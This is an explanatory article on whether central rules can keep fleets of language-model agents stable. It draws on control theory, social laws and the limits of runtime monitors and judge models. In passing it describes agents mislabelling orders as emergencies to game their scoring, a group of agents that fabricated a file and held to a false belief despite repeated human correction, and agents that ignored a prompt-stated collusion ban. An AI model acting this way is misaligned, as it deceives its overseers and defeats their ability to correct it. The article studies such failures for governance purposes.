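# Can central rules keep many autonomous AI agents stable? Federated control of multi-agent systems

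## What does it mean to govern many autonomous agents from a centre?

In federated control, many AI agents each decide how to do their own work within rules that a centre sets for all of them, much as drivers pick their own routes but follow the same traffic code. Control engineers worked on the same problem in the 1970s for power grids and traffic signals. It now also concerns ordinary companies, which have begun to run very large numbers of agents built on language models. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents on Agent 365, its management platform, since May. Whether central rules can keep such populations stable depends a good deal on which of at least five meanings of "stable" is used.

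### Agents and populations

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and acts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, divides agents built on language models into three parts. The model works out the next step. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in, and further software, the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. A purchasing agent of this kind reads the stock level, asks a supplier for a quote, places an order, reads the confirmation and starts again. A model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent, because it does not repeat this loop. Words such as "plan" and "decide" are shorthand here for patterns in a program's output, and Reid and colleagues do not take them to imply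 human-like understanding or intent.

A population is a number of agents running in the same environment. They may differ in design or all be copies of one specification, each with its own task and its own record of past events. The population becomes a multi-agent system once one agent can affect what another does or knows. Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages, for example by editing the same file or drawing on the same stock. Reid and colleagues point out that the whole can then behave in ways that no single agent's design fully predicts.

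### What the centre fixes and what the agents choose

A retail chain might have 20 purchasing agents, one for each sales region, that fill one shared warehouse and spend from one weekly budget of 100,000. This is only slightly ahead of current practice. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes agents that already negotiate terms and close deals with suppliers.

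The centre is the person, organisation or program that sets rules for all the agents. Here it is the chain's head office. A central rule is a constraint that the centre places on each agent or on the agents' combined actions. "Buy only from approved suppliers" applies to each agent separately, while "Spend no more than 100,000 a week in total" applies to their combined spending, so an agent could break it even if nothing in its own accounts looks wrong. Within such rules, the agents choose what to buy, how much, when and what price to accept.

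A region is a group of agents that share local conditions and may adapt to them. In the example, each region has one agent and covers a geographic area, but a region can have several agents and need not be geographic. All the agents that buy frozen food could form one, for instance. The chain in the example owns every agent. When several organisations deploy agents under one agreed framework, the arrangement is federated governance. This is the middle of three tiers that Reid and colleagues distinguish by how much common authority binds the agents.

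### Between full command and no rules

Head office could instead compute all 20 order lists itself and have the agents only send them. Or it could set no common rules, and each agent would buy what looked best for its region. If each spent a modest 6,000, the chain would spend 120,000.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered the same choice for mobile robots. They rejected having a single programmer dictate every movement, because the robots in one building may have many owners and because every arrival or departure would mean reprogramming the others. They also found it unworkable to let robots settle each conflict as it comes up, because appeals would overwhelm a central arbiter or the robots would have to negotiate at every step. They instead proposed social laws, which are restrictions that every programmer accepts in advance and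 can rely on the others to accept. For example, if all robots keep to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without needing an arbiter.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also examined how strict such a law should be. They proved that two traffic laws, one stricter than the other, prevent all collisions on an idealised grid of n by n squares, provided every programmer obeys them. The stricter law sends every robot round one fixed circuit through all the squares, and each robot reaches its target in a number of steps that grows with n². This can be very slow. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot whose target lies one square behind it has to make 9,999 moves. The looser law lays one-way lanes over the grid and lets each robot choose its own route, giving way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. Routes can then come close to the shortest, but each robot must be able to detect others one square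 away, whereas the fixed circuit works for robots with no sensors.

*Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) turns this preference for looser laws into a criterion. A law is useful if the agents can still achieve their goals under it, and a useful law is minimal if it constrains them as little as possible. A minimal law leaves an agent the most room to change its behaviour when its abilities or objectives change, without interfering with the others. For the retail chain, this criterion favours a cap on total spending over 20 fixed shopping lists. Finding a useful law can still be hard for head office. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that doing so automatically, from a description of the agents and their possible goals, is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast on every large case.

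### Why a centre leaves decisions local, and what it gives up

Athans (1978), in *Advances and Open Problems on the Control of Large Scale Systems*, made the engineering case for moving decisions away from the centre long before language-model agents existed. Athans surveyed power networks, urban traffic, data networks and factories, and observed that the standard design methods all assumed a controller with instant access to every measurement. In large systems, measurements have to travel over a communication network, which costs money and can fail. Athans reported that only about 30% of network resources on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, carried real information, while the other 70% were used for messages that controlled the traffic.

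Head office has similar reasons to let the purchasing agents decide for themselves. A supplier's offer may lapse in ten minutes, before a request for approval reaches anyone who can grant it. The northern agent may also know from a supplier's email that a road is closed, and much of what it learns this way never reaches a central database. Regions may also hold supplier contracts or customer records that they are not allowed to share, and an agent that decides locally can report a total without sending the records.

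The volume of purchases is also a problem. If each of the 20 agents makes 30 purchases a day and staff spend five minutes reviewing each one, head office needs 50 hours of staff time a day. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents: 20 agents form 190 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 200 form 19,900. A single planner would have to allow for all of these pairs, and all purchasing would stop if it failed.

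In exchange, the centre gives up some efficiency. A planner with complete information and unlimited time could always do at least as well as the 20 agents by copying their choices, and could often do better, for instance by merging five small orders into one that earns a discount. The centre also gives up foresight, because it knows what it has forbidden but learns what the agents do within those limits only as they do it. This can be a problem with software. As Reid and colleagues note, a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can step in, and a flaw in one specification recurs in every copy, which has no real equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently.

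### From control rooms to agent fleets

Athans described two levels of control. A strategic level works slowly, from simplified models, and sets targets. A tactical level measures departures from those targets and corrects them in real time. Nearly half a century later, Du and Chan (2026) found the same two layers in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, their survey of language models in physical control systems. The language model is the slow supervisor, which revises goals and limits every few seconds or minutes. A conventional controller, whose behaviour engineers can certify, makes corrections at millisecond intervals to keep the machinery steady.

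A fleet of office agents reverses this arrangement. The language models are the local layer, and the slow supervisor is a head office with a rulebook. No certified controller sits beneath the models to catch a bad decision. Du and Chan name the lack of formal stability proofs as the central open problem even for systems with such a controller, so guarantees from classical control do not automatically carry over to fleets without one.

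Companies are still building the central layer. Microsoft describes customers whose sales team builds agents on one platform, data team on another and developers on a third. Microsoft's Agent 365 lists these agents in one registry, gives each an identity, applies access policies and lets administrators revoke access. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) announced in June that it was adopting the product for "centralized governance and control" of agents across its systems and business processes. Tech Times' *KPMG Deploys Microsoft Agent 365 to Govern AI Agents* (2026) makes the fair point that such an announcement is evidence of intentions and tools, and that there are no results yet.

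Registering 50 million agents does not connect them into one system. In conversations with firms up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent hands pieces of a task to several others. Elsewhere, agents mostly interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. The purchasing agents that share a warehouse are coupled in this way, and the coupling can matter even if nobody designed it.

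### Five meanings of "stable"

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines multi-agent stability as resilience against failures that arise from interaction, such as feedback loops and cascades. It advises testing agents together even when each has passed its own evaluation. The advice is sound, but the definition is too broad for stability to be proved or measured. The research behind it uses narrower properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

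**Disturbances die out.** Control engineers use "stable" in this sense. A state is stable by Aleksandr Lyapunov's definition if, for any margin around it, however narrow, a system that starts close enough to the state never leaves that margin. Engineers usually also want the departure to shrink to zero. Suppose a late lorry leaves the warehouse 1,000 crates short. If the agents' combined orders close half the gap each week, the shortage falls to 500, then 250, then 125. If all 20 agents notice the shortage and each orders the full 1,000, it becomes a surplus of 19,000. Language models add further disturbances because the same prompt can produce different answers, so the realistic hope is that departures stay within some bound. Du and Chan sketch when this should hold. The underlying loop must tolerate small errors, and the model's errors must be bounded in probability. They present the sketch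 as a design template and say it is not a theorem.

**Agents converge** when the differences between them disappear and do not return. The 20 agents might have to agree on one delivery day. Even if all of them name Tuesday, they may not have converged, because half might switch to Wednesday after another round of messages. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes answers that happen to match, which may oscillate, from agreement that persists as the agents keep reasoning. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds does not show which of the two the agents have reached.

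**A limit is never crossed.** Mathematically, a system that starts inside a set of acceptable states never leaves it. Weekly spending that swings for ever between 40,000 and 99,000 satisfies the budget rule, though it never settles. If spending jumps to 130,000 after a supply shock and then returns smoothly to 90,000, the disturbance has died out, but the chain has still broken its budget.

**No agent gains by deviating.** This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. Early work on social laws assumed that agents would obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out in *Stable social laws* that when different designers build the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow. A single owner can cause the same problem by scoring agents carelessly. Suppose each region may spend 5,000 a week, and more in an emergency, and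 head office scores each agent only on whether its region's shelves are full. An agent then gains by labelling ordinary orders as emergencies. Total spending may be an acceptable 98,000 this week even though every agent would already be better off asking for more.

**The arrangement itself lasts.** Head office might keep spending under the cap for 51 weeks, then lose the scheme in the 52nd because the six largest regions pull out of the shared budget. It might also grant so many exceptions that the cap formally remains but no longer limits any region's spending. Conversely, a budgeting scheme can survive for years while the regions overspend every month.

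None of the five guarantees a good result. Suppose all 20 agents buy from one supplier, which charges 12 a crate, and together they spend 96,000 a week on 8,000 crates. A rival would charge 10 if the whole chain moved, but 14 to any region that moved alone. The agents agree, the budget holds, and they return to the same supplier after any interruption. No region gains by leaving, and head office sees no reason to change the rules, so the chain wastes 16,000 a week indefinitely.

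Experiments with language models support this. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examined agents that choose which groups to join, and found that stability depended mainly on whether an agent gives the same answer when it faces the same choice again. Agents that consistently prefer a worse group still help to produce a stable outcome, whereas inconsistent agents disrupt it even if their judgement is excellent. In the experiments, 73.2% of outcomes were Nash stable, well above the minimum that the paper's theorem guarantees. The theorem assumes that the agents' choices are independent, which may well not be true of copies of a single model.

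*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the Gradient study, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest treated the file as proof that the list had been real and had recently become corrupted, and the whole group turned to recovering it. People repeatedly told the agents that there had never been a list, but the agents carried on. We can't tell from one episode how often this happens, but the group had converged, and it returned to its shared belief after every disturbance, including those meant to correct it.

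## Which system-wide rules can agents with only a local view keep?

A purchasing agent that sees only its own region's accounts cannot tell whether its next order will push the chain's weekly spending past the 100,000 limit. Head office can enforce the limit in several ways, but each either blocks some spending that the limit allows or takes away some of the agents' independence.

### The budget rule in numbers

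Fixed quotas are the simplest answer. If each of 20 regions may spend 5,000 a week, each agent can check the limit against its own accounts, and the total cannot exceed 100,000 even if the network is down all week. But if 8 regions need 10,000 each one week and the other 12 need nothing, the eight may spend only 40,000 between them, even though the 80,000 they need is within the overall limit.

Letting each agent's limit vary with local conditions does not help much. Head office could let an agent spend more when its region is busy, but all 20 regions might be busy in the same week, so the busy-week limits would still have to add up to 100,000 or less. To do better, head office needs information about the regions as a group, such as how many can be busy at once. If that number is never more than 8, it can allow 10,000 to a busy region and 1,600 to a quiet one, and the total never exceeds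 99,200. This guarantee depends on the forecast being right, since a ninth busy region could bring the total to 107,600.

A shared counter of the chain's spending removes the waste, because the eight busy regions can see how much money remains. The counter fails when agents act on old readings. Suppose the regions have spent 94,000 and 6,000 remains. The northern and southern agents both read the counter before either places an order, and each then orders 5,000 of goods. The total reaches 104,000, which is 4,000 over the limit, although each agent followed the rule based on the figure it had read.

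Head office can prevent this by having the counter reserve money in the same step that checks the balance. The northern agent's request then lowers the balance to 1,000 before the counter checks the southern agent's request, which it rejects. But every purchase in the chain then has to wait for the counter, and none can go ahead when the counter is down.

Alternatively, a safety margin lets agents work from slightly old readings. Suppose no purchase may exceed 500, and an agent makes a new one only after its previous one has appeared on the counter. Any reading then misses at most one purchase from each of the 19 other agents, or 9,500. If agents buy only while the counter shows at least 10,000 remaining, which covers those purchases and the agent's own, the chain cannot overspend, but up to 10,000 of the budget may go unused each week. The margin grows with the purchase limit, and a limit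 of 5,000 would require a margin of 100,000, the whole budget.

### Controllability and co-observability

Control theorists have a general account of which rules local controllers can keep. Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, trace it to Ramadge and Wonham, who modelled a system as a finite automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states, and events move it from one state to another. A run is a sequence of events, and a rule specifies which runs are permitted. A supervisor watches the events and disables some of them to prevent runs that break the rule.

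There are some events that no supervisor can disable. L is the set of all runs the system can produce, K is the set of permitted runs (including every beginning of a permitted run) and U is the set of events that cannot be disabled. The rule K is *controllable* if KU ∩ L ⊆ K, meaning that no event in U can turn a permitted run into a forbidden one. For example, if a supplier may add a surcharge of up to 500 at the end of the week, a spending cap of 100,000 is not controllable, because a surcharge can break it when the agents have already spent 99,800. Head office has to stop orders at 99,500 instead. Komenda and Masopust note in *A Bridge between Decentralized and Coordination Control* that a least restrictive tightening of this kind always exists, because combining all the controllable rules inside K gives another controllable rule.

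Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, studied how several local supervisors can enforce a global rule. Each supervisor observes only some events and can disable only some. In the basic design, an event goes ahead unless some supervisor disables it, and a supervisor that is unsure lets it pass. This design requires a second property, *co-observability*. Whenever the next step would break the rule, at least one supervisor that can disable that step must be able to tell from its own observations that the step is forbidden. The step must therefore be forbidden after every permitted run that looks the same to that supervisor. Rudie and Wonham proved that supervisors can achieve exactly the permitted behaviour if and only if the rule is both controllable and co-observable.

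A budget limit, for example, can fail this test. Suppose 10,000 remains in the budget, and the northern and southern regions can each place one order for 4,000. After ordering closes, a shared lorry costing 4,000 is due to leave, and either region's supervisor can cancel it. If only one region has ordered, the lorry brings the total cost to 8,000, which is within budget. If both have, it brings the total to 12,000. Each supervisor sees only its own region's order. When both regions have ordered, neither supervisor can rule out that the other region ordered nothing, so both let the lorry go and the chain overspends.

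The northern supervisor could cancel the lorry every time its own region orders. That keeps the budget but also cancels lawful lorries, much as quotas block lawful spending. A single message about the northern order would keep the budget without these needless cancellations. Komenda and Masopust use such messages in their method. They work out which events the supervisors must report to each other so that the global rule splits into local ones, then compute each supervisor separately. In their example of a blocked tunnel, supervisors that observe no problem themselves must still close the streets leading to it.

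Another solution is to change what happens when supervisors are unsure. Suppose the lorry leaves only if at least one supervisor is sure that leaving is lawful. The supervisor of a region that has not ordered is sure, because there is at most one order. If both regions have ordered, neither supervisor is sure, and the lorry stays. The supervisors can now enforce the rule with the same local views and no messages, so a rule that fails under one way of combining decisions may be enforceable under another.

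Unlike controllable rules, co-observable rules have no single best tightening in general. For example, head office can give every region a quota of 5,000, or it can give eight named regions 10,000 and the rest 1,600. Both schemes keep the cap. But if every agent followed whichever scheme was more generous to its region, the eight could spend 80,000 and the other twelve 60,000, for a total of 140,000, which exceeds the cap. Head office has to choose which regions get the slack, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

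Checking for co-observability also becomes slow as agents multiply, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of supervisors, though only polynomially with the number of states. A method that tracked one of ten states for each of 20 supervisors could face 10²⁰ combinations. Tsitsiklis had already shown that control problems can be intractable even for one supervisor with a partial view, and Rudie and Willems (1993) extended that work in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*.

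### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Sometimes even pooling all the agents' observations does not help. Tripakis gives a minimal case in *Decentralized Observation Problems* (2005), in which one observer records only event *a*, the other records only event *b*, and the system produces either *ab* or *ba*. Suppose the southern agent may claim a supplier's discount only after the northern agent has signed the contract. If their logs share no clock, head office can read both in full and still not know whether the signing came before the claim.

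Tripakis (2001) proved in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* that no program can always tell head office in advance whether it will face this problem. The program would take one finite automaton for everything the system can do, another for the lawful runs, and a list of the events that each observer records. It would have to determine whether complete logs from all the observers always show if a run was lawful. An algorithm exists for one observer, but for two or more the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Tripakis used this result to show that a related problem of decentralised control is also undecidable.

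Small changes to the question make it decidable again. It is decidable if each observer sends only a yes or a no and the centre requires either all of them, or at least one, to be yes. It is also decidable if the observers communicate while the system runs, over a network that delivers every message in order and within a fixed time. The undecidability proof for two observers relies on runs that are unlawful at some point but become lawful later. If every beginning of a lawful run must itself be lawful, and the same holds for possible runs, Tripakis's proof needs three observers, and the case of two was still open in 2005.

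For control, Komenda and Masopust report that an algorithm can decide whether local supervisors exist that keep a system within a safety rule. The problem becomes undecidable if the system must also be nonblocking, which means that it can always still complete its task. Most users of agents would want both properties. Head office, for example, would normally want the agents to spend lawfully and never get stuck with the shelves half full.

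A particular fleet may still be possible to analyse. If the 20 agents can place only a limited number of orders a week, the possible runs form a finite list, and a program can compare them pair by pair, though the list may be far too long in practice. Head office should not expect a tool that works for every rulebook and every division of information. Even a small rulebook does not guarantee an answer. Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* that two conditions engineers rely on in modular designs are undecidable, even with only five kinds of event.

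Limited memory can also prevent agents from detecting a fault. Suppose one agent logs orders, another logs payments, and the only possible fault is a string of extra payments at the end. Tripakis uses an abstract version of this case. Head office can detect the fault by comparing the two totals, but the totals can grow without bound, so agents with a fixed amount of memory will eventually lose count. Language-model agents should probably keep such totals in a database rather than in the model's working text.

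### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that observes every action cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

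The proof uses three limits on such a monitor. It sees only one run, so whether a run complies with the policy must depend on that run alone. It cannot see the future, so it must stop a run that is in breach now, even if later steps would have corrected the breach. It must act after a finite number of steps, so every breach must be detectable at some definite point. The rule "Total spending never exceeds 100,000" meets all three conditions, but "Every empty shelf is eventually full again" does not, because an agent that has left a shelf empty for a month could still fill it tomorrow. A ban on leaking information fails the first condition, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs.

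A deadline can turn a promise into a safety property. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits for ever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a set time" is. Similarly, if the rule is "fill every empty shelf within 48 hours", a monitor can tell exactly when it is broken. The monitor can halt the agent, but that neither keeps the deadline from passing nor fills the shelf, so someone else has to restock it.

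Schneider also found that several halting monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so head office can use one for the budget and another for the list of approved suppliers. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, which is why quotas keep the cap. The strictest monitor forbids every action, which is safe but prevents the agents from doing any work.

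Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that monitors can enforce more rules if they can edit a program's actions. Their monitor can suppress an action that the program attempts, or insert one on its behalf. For example, a rule might require a program that does anything to eventually run an audit. The monitor holds back every action while the program continues as if each had succeeded. It releases the whole sequence once the audit runs, much as a database commits a transaction, and if the audit never runs, none of the actions take effect.

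This technique works when a run that obeys the rule keeps returning to a point where the actions so far satisfy it. It does not work for "every order eventually gets paid" if orders overlap. The agents may pay for Monday's order after placing Tuesday's, and for Tuesday's after placing Wednesday's, so at least one order is always unpaid. The monitor would then hold back their actions forever, even though they pay for every order.

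Ligatti and colleagues point out a more basic limit. A monitor can hold back an action only if it can convincingly pretend that the action has happened. It can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to let the email go out, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Much of what purchasing agents do is like this, since a supplier can't confirm an order it hasn't received.

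*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out what this means for language-model agents with tools. Ray considers an admission check, which each proposed action must pass before it takes irreversible effect. Ray proves that if such a check may never interfere with lawful behaviour, it can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose relevant history it can track. It cannot, for example, enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Once the check lets a payment through, it cannot recall the money if no confirmation arrives. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. Letting the check replace one action with another does not help, but an escrow account might, because it would hold the money until the confirmation came.

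### Rules that still let agents do their work

Research on social laws requires a law to be useful as well as safe. Shoham and Tennenholtz define usefulness through *focal states*, the situations that an agent may need to move between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever lawful actions the other agents take. A budget rule that forbids all purchases is safe, but it is not useful if an agent must buy something to move between two focal states.

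Suppose the shared warehouse receives 8,000 crates a week and a region with low shelves needs up to 350 to fill them. A limit of 400 crates per region is useful, because all 20 regions can draw their full allowance. With a limit of 300, a region might not be able to fill its shelves. With a limit of 500, 16 regions could take everything and leave none for the other four. A law has to restrict the other agents enough to make each agent's plans reliable, but leave each agent enough freedom to carry them out.

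*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives an example of a rule that defeats its own purpose. The system's designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on a 10-kilometre road but has set a speed limit of 15 kilometres an hour. A car that obeys the limit needs at least 40 minutes, so it can meet the goal only by speeding. If the limit were 20 kilometres an hour, a car could make the trip in 30 minutes and satisfy both the limit and the goal.

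Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that useful laws are hard to find by translating a standard hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a problem of law-making. The puzzle has many clauses, each with three options, and the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause has at least one true option. In the law-making version, an agent has to get past one state for each clause, and each option is an action that could take it forward. The action works only if the law forbids the opposite action. A ban that helps the agent past one clause may therefore remove the action it needs at another, and finding a useful law amounts to solving the whole puzzle.

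Finding a useful law is easier when the problem has more structure. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time if an agent's state divides into a fairly small number of parts, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. Purchasing may well have some of this structure, since a rule about payment dates has little to do with one about refrigerated storage. Head office also has to find the law only once, before the agents start, unless the fleet changes.

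### Vague rules and actions that nobody can list

All these theorems assume that someone can describe the possible events and sort runs into lawful and unlawful. Most also assume that the controls work, or that agents obey. Each assumption is harder to justify for language-model agents, which may not obey even a clear rule. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets and found that a ban on collusion stated only in the agents' prompts brought no reliable improvement.

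Actions are hard to list when an agent has general-purpose tools. *Tether* (2026) compares ways of writing a rule that forbids an agent from uploading a copy of a confidential file unless it has since rewritten the copy. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule can refer to those operations directly. If it uses a command line, each event is a string of text, and the rule can only be approximate because there are too many ways to copy a file to list them all.

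A rule can also be hard to enforce because it is vague. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether payments to one recipient stay under a daily cap, or whether the assistant has sent anything after the user withdrew access. But the rule "Never email personal information to someone who is not on the approved list" needs a fallible judge, usually another model, to decide what counts as personal information. Ray proves that no way of processing the same information can beat the best trade-off it allows between missed violations and false alarms.

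Ray also measured that trade-off, with 23 judge models and 132 short instructions, of which 35 were harmful. Every judge had to block everything to be certified as missing at most 5% of violations, but each calibration used only about half of the harmful instructions, which is too few to certify 5% even for a judge that catches them all. With a 10% target, one judge, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. In separate trials with a working agent, a check based on a small judge model intervened in 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

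Rules about whole sequences of actions have a similar drawback. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests such rules because a harmful sequence can consist of tool calls that each look ordinary. Its generic rules raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that monitors for these agents guarantee safety for only one or a few steps, and that no current system reliably extends this guarantee to whole tasks at scale.

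The older theory applies best where head office controls a narrow channel. If money can leave the chain only through one payment tool, and that tool reserves funds as it checks the balance, the cap holds whatever the models output. The rule should also be simple. Ray shows that a program can always work out whether a rule will ever block anything if the rule meets certain restrictions. Two of these are that its totals never fall, as with money spent this week, and that it compares each total only with a fixed limit, not with another total. For rules with two totals that can fall as well as rise, as refunds might require, no program can always work this out.

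Vague rules must be replaced with ones that a program can check. Head office might replace "buy only from reputable suppliers" with a list of approved names. The list will shut out a good new supplier and admit an old one that has started to cheat. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into automatic checks, warns that a check without judgement applies a policy exactly as written, including its defects.

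## When do well-behaved agents form an unstable system?

Twenty purchasing agents can follow every rule that head office sets and still push the warehouse's stock further from its target each week. This happens when they react too strongly to each other or to a quantity they share. Testing the agents one at a time will not reveal the problem, because each may be stable on its own, in the engineering sense that disturbances die out.

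### How many agents can correct the same error

Let x be the warehouse's shortage in crates, with a surplus counted as negative. Each week all N agents read x, and each orders an extra kx crates. The fraction k is the agent's gain, or how strongly it responds. Together the agents order Nkx crates, so the next week's shortage is

x′ = (1 − Nk)x.

The shortage dies out only if 1 − Nk is between −1 and 1, so Nk must be between 0 and 2. Suppose each agent corrects only 15% of the shortage it sees. A shortage of 1,000 crates then changes as follows.

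| Agents | Weekly factor | After one week | After ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 850 short | 197 short |
| 7 | −0.05 | 50 over | back to normal |
| 13 | −0.95 | 950 over | 599 short |
| 14 | −1.10 | 1,100 over | 2,594 short |
| 20 | −2.00 | 2,000 over | 1,024,000 short |

The budget or the size of the warehouse would cap the swings long before the last figure, but it would not end them.

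Old information makes instability more likely. If the agents act on last week's reading, next week's shortage is this week's shortage minus Nk times last week's, and Nk must stay below 1 for the system to be stable. Seven agents with a gain of 0.15 clear a shortage almost at once when their readings are fresh, but with week-old readings they produce swings that grow by about 2.5% a week. If the readings are two weeks old, Nk must stay below about 0.62.

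For 20 agents, k must therefore be below 0.1 with fresh readings, below 0.05 with readings one week old and below 0.031 with readings two weeks old. A per-agent limit that is safe for a small fleet can fail for a larger one. Head office might test a 15% limit on ten agents and approve it because each shortage turns into a surplus half its size and then fades away. The same limit fails once the fleet reaches 14 agents, even though each agent behaves as before.

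If the agents have different gains, the sum of the gains replaces Nk. Head office can then divide a total gain among the agents, but it has to revise the shares whenever agents join. It could also put one agent in charge of corrections, or make the agents act in turn, each with a fresh reading. Twenty agents with a gain of 0.15 that take turns reduce a shortage of 1,000 crates to 39 in a single round, because each responds only to the shortage that remains. However, every agent has to wait for the ones before it.

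This algebra describes an idealised fleet. A language model has no fixed k and may order 10% of the shortage one week and 40% the next.

### Disturbances that keep coming

Shortages rarely come singly. Lorries are late every week, so a more useful property is *input-to-state stability*, which limits the error while disturbances continue. In the form that Du and Chan give, the error must satisfy

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far).

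The function β starts from the initial error and shrinks to zero over time. The function γ turns the size of the disturbances into a lasting error, which is zero without disturbances. In a system with this property, the effect of the starting point fades, and small disturbances leave only small errors.

Suppose up to 100 crates go astray each week, in either direction. In the stock model with fresh readings, the lasting error can then reach 100 / (1 − |1 − Nk|) crates. With a gain of 0.15, this is 667 crates for one agent, 105 for seven and 2,000 for thirteen. Adding agents reduces the error at first, then increases it well before the fleet becomes unstable. A head office that checks only for stability would find that 13 agents pass, even though the warehouse could be off by a quarter of its weekly 8,000 crates.

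The same reasoning applies to parts that disturb each other. Suppose the chain's agents stock up when the price rises, because they expect further rises, while a supplier's pricing agent raises the price when orders grow. The chain's agents order 1.5% more for every 1% rise in price, and the supplier's agent adds 0.5% to the price for every 1% rise in orders. An accidental price rise of 10% then leads to 15% more orders, a further 7.5% on the price, 11.25% more orders and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, and the price ends up 40% higher than it started.

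If the supplier's gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the buyers behave as before, the price increases are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and keep growing. Each side settles at once when the other stays constant, so testing them separately would find nothing wrong.

The *small-gain condition* covers both cases. If two stable parts have gains a and b, the loop between them is stable when ab < 1. The first part's deviation is at most d plus b times the second's, where d is an outside disturbance, and the second's is at most a times the first's. Substituting the second bound into the first limits the first part's deviation to d / (1 − ab). In the example, ab was first 0.75, which multiplied the disturbance by four, and then 1.2, for which the formula gives no limit.

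The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It counts only the size of the responses, so it also rejects some stable loops in which the parts damp each other. For a larger group, if each of N agents responds to every other agent with gain g, the system is stable when (N − 1)g is less than 1. This allows a gain of up to about 0.053 for twenty agents, and about half that for forty.

In principle this suits federated control, because each agent can limit its own gain without knowing what the others are doing. But a language model may not have a useful gain. Du and Chan point out that these models lack the boundedness and smooth dependence on inputs that analyses of other learned controllers rely on. An agent that buys normally at 11.99 a crate and cancels everything at 12.01 has an enormous gain between those prices, even if it hardly responds to price changes elsewhere. Rephrasing an email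 might change an agent's behavior just as abruptly.

### Errors that local controllers cannot move

In the cases so far, the agents have been too forceful. They can also be unable to influence an error at all, whatever gains head office sets.

Suppose the chain's stock record differs from the true stock, and the ordering software builds each week's orders on the last, so the gap grows by 10% a week in whichever direction it started. Uncorrected, a gap of 100 crates becomes 259 in ten weeks. Only the southern agent sees the physical count, only the northern agent can correct the record, and they exchange no messages. The northern agent therefore can't tell how large a correction to make, or even whether to raise or lower the record. A single controller with both the count and the authority to correct the record would fix it in a week.

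*On the Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems* (Wang and Davison, 1973) proves that local controllers can stabilise a linear system if and only if all its fixed modes die out unaided. A mode is a pattern of behaviour that grows or shrinks at its own rate. The matrix A describes how the system evolves by itself. Agent i observes Cᵢx, where x is the system's state, and acts through Bᵢ with gains Kᵢ, so the whole system evolves according to A + ΣBᵢKᵢCᵢ. A *fixed mode* is an eigenvalue of this matrix that stays the same for every choice of the gains. Giving the controllers memory does not change it either. In the example, the growth rate of 10% is a fixed mode, so no setting of the two agents will remove it.

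The theorem applies to linear, time-invariant controllers, whose settings do not change as they run. In some systems, a time-varying controller can deal with a fixed mode because one agent can signal to another through its effects on the system. A time-varying controller would not fix the stock record, because nothing the southern agent does reaches the northern agent, but a message with the weekly count would fix it.

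Fixed modes are easy to check for, whereas the questions about observation that Tripakis identified are undecidable. An engineer with a linear model can choose local gains at random and compute the eigenvalues. Any that also appear when all gains are zero are almost certainly fixed modes. Head office seldom has such a model of its agents, but it can do a rougher check. For each important error, it can ask whether some agent can both see it and act on it or, if not, whether a message connects an agent that sees it to one that can act.

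### What agents miss if they watch only their neighbours

Some systems are stable at any given size but perform worse as they grow. A column of automated cars is the standard example. Each car tries to keep a constant distance from the car ahead and measures only that distance. Any one car can do this well behind a steady leader.

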